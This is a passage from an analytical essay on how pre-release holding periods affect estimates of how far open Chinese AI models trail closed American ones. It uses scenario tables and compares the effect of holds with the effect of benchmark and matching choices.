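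The argument also has weak points. Among its limitations, Epoch AI mentions only the closed developers' unreleased models, but an open developer also has its model before it publishes the weights, and nobody has documented for how long. For Kimi K3, scaling01 counts to the first day of hosted access. Counting to the release of the weights 11 days later raises the upper figure from 5.3 to 5.7 months, and those 11 days are part of Moonshot's hold.

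The best evidence of long American holds also comes from a higher capability level than those the four-month average covers. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its cybersecurity capabilities, and no open model had reached its general level by July. The average is based on open models that score between about 146 and 152. American companies had passed those levels in 2025 with models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were less dangerous than Mythos Preview. Several closed developers were also close together at those levels, which tends to shorten a group's hold.

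Models can be missing on the follower's side too. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public results for a score, and its May table lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, without a score. A later version of the index scored that model below Kimi K2.6, so leaving it out made no difference. If it had scored above Kimi K2.6, leaving it out would have made the gap look too large.

The caveat is probably right about the direction of the error. But the existence of better models in closed developers' reserves does not show that the gap in months is too small, or by how much.

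### The four-month estimate with four sets of holds

Epoch AI writes that calculating the gap in points is simple because release dates are "observed without uncertainty". The dates themselves are certain, but relying on them means that the 90% interval of 7 to 11 points leaves out any uncertainty about holding periods. Epoch AI gives no interval for the four-month gap.

The table shows both figures corrected for four sets of holding periods. The points column uses the rates of improvement from Epoch AI's table, about 13 points a year for closed models and 8 for open ones.

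| Scenario | Leader's hold | Follower's hold | True lead | True gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal holds | 1 month | 1 month | 4 months | 8.4 |
| Leader somewhat slower to release | 1.4 months | 0.5 months | 4.9 months | 9.2 |
| Leader much slower to release | 3.5 months | 0.5 months | 7 months | 11.5 |
| Follower slower to release | 1 month | 3 months | 2 months | 7.1 |

In the first row, longer equal holds would change only the gap in points, by 0.4 per month. In the third row, the corrected gap is above the top of the published interval, although the scores are unchanged.

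The leader's 1.4-month hold runs from first internal use of Mythos Preview to its limited launch, and the 3.5-month hold runs from that same first use to the general release of Fable 5. The third row is best read as a high estimate because it is based on treating a delay that Anthropic made for unusual reasons as typical of every closed developer.

The half-month hold assumed for the follower is based on Lambert's view of Chinese labs, and it may be too short. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after offering the model on its servers. In a 15-day hold, that would leave only four days for all the work between reaching the level and announcing the model. If the follower's hold were 1.4 months instead, the second scenario would again give a true lead of four months.

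No documented case supports the holding period in the fourth row, though the possibility isn't ruled out by any record of Chinese holds. A developer could hold a model that long if it delayed releasing the weights to sell access first, or to prepare its software for Chinese chips.

The second row seems the most plausible of the four for the levels that open models reached in early 2026. It assumes that the leader holds its model for several weeks, which fits the known testing periods, and that the follower holds its model for less time. The correction of about one month matches the month that scaling01 would add for safety testing, though neither figure comes from a measured difference.

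### Corrections for particular models

When an estimate matches the follower to a named model, the analyst can use what is known about that model's holding period instead of a general scenario. For example, the date outside testers got access to GPT-5 shows that it was held for at least 28 days, or 0.9 months.

For each of five levels, the table's last column adds the leader's hold to the measured lead. A full correction would also subtract the follower's hold, which is unknown in every row.

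| Leader's model | Follower's model | Measured lead | Leader's known hold | Lead before subtracting the follower's hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | First Chinese model to surpass it, May 2024 | 14 months | At most 6.4 to 7.4 months | At most 20 to 21 months |
| o3 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 months | At least 3.8 months | At least 13.2 months |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8.5 months | At least 0.9 months | At least 9.5 months |
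| Opus 4.5 (simulated cyberattacks) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6.7 months | At least 0.4 months | At least 7.1 months |
| Opus 4.6 (separate cyber tasks) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4.3 months | At least 0.4 months | At least 4.7 months |

The first row is the 14-month maximum in Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries. The full six or seven months apply only if the August 2022 version already scored as high as the released one. The o3 row has a similar weakness, because the strong scores OpenAI announced in December 2024 were on particular benchmarks, not on the Epoch index. Kimi K2.5 and o3 are also within each other's margins of error.

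We can say fairly firmly from the GPT-5 row that CAISI's eight-month estimate is too long only if DeepSeek held V4 Pro for longer than OpenAI held GPT-5, which was at least four weeks. The two cyber rows are less informative because their minimum holds are so short.

These corrections could also change how much the American lead seems to have shrunk. Between the GPT-4 and GPT-5 rows, the measured lead falls by 5.5 months, from 14 to 8.5. If Chinese holds stayed the same, the true lead could have fallen by as much as 11 or 12 months, because OpenAI held GPT-4 much longer than it is known to have held GPT-5. The actual fall was smaller if OpenAI had GPT-5 long before the outside tester did, or if GPT-4 reached its final level late. The two rows also come from different indices.

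### Holds, matching rules and benchmarks

Holding periods are one of several factors that move an estimate by months. The table compares the effect of holding periods with the effects of the matching rule and the tests.

| What changes | First figure | Second figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rule: not significantly worse, or higher score (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |
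| Benchmarks: DeepSeek's own selection, or CAISI's (CAISI) | 2 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| Benchmarks: public, or private (threshold analysis) | 4 to 6 months | 8 to 10 months | 4 months |
| Index: Artificial Analysis, or Epoch (scaling01 on Kimi K3) | 1.5 months | 5.3 months | 3.8 months |
| Cyber tests: separate tasks, or simulated attacks (AISI on GLM-5.2) | 4.3 months | 6.7 months | 2.4 months |
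| Holds: equal, or leader 1.4 and follower 0.5 months | 4 months | 4.9 months | 0.9 months |
| Holds: equal, or leader 3.5 and follower 0.5 months | 4 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| Holds: equal, or leader 1 and follower 3 months | 4 months | 2 months | −2 months |

The most plausible correction for holding periods is smaller than any of the other differences. In three of the four comparisons, even the largest correction is smaller than the effect of choosing different benchmarks. Someone who wants to know whether China is two or eight months behind should therefore look first at the benchmarks.

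Some of these choices are better than others. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which ones to report. The commentator scaling01 objects that the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used ranking, gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and to agent tasks, in which the model carries out a series of actions. scaling01 thinks the index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability.

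Private benchmarks are harder for developers to train for, which is a reason to trust the longer gaps they show. But they can also exaggerate those gaps. To keep their questions secret, some evaluators run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. Some benchmarks also include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

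Errors in a single model's score also affect the estimated lead. scaling01's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch AI's May table, the lower limit is about the score of GPT-5.2, released 7.1 months before Kimi K3, and the upper limit is the score of GPT-5.5, released 2.8 months before. The resulting 4.3-month range in the lead is nearly as wide as the five months between the lowest and highest hold scenarios.

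An analyst should settle these questions before correcting for holds, because the choice of test determines which of the leader's models the follower has matched, and therefore which holds matter. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on DeepSeek's own benchmarks, but it matches GPT-5 on CAISI's.

Holds could still matter more for trends than for any single estimate. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber in 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. If closed developers had started holding their models two or three months longer, the measured gap could have narrowed this much without any change in the true gap. But longer holds on all closed models would also have shortened the measured gap in general ability, which Epoch AI found was four months in 2026, up from an earlier average of three. Such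 holds therefore cannot easily explain the narrowing in cyber, unless the true lead in general ability grew by several months at the same time. Longer holds on only the models with strong cyber skills could explain it, but Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the closed models that AISI matched, went on general release, and nothing published suggests that Anthropic held either of them for unusually long.
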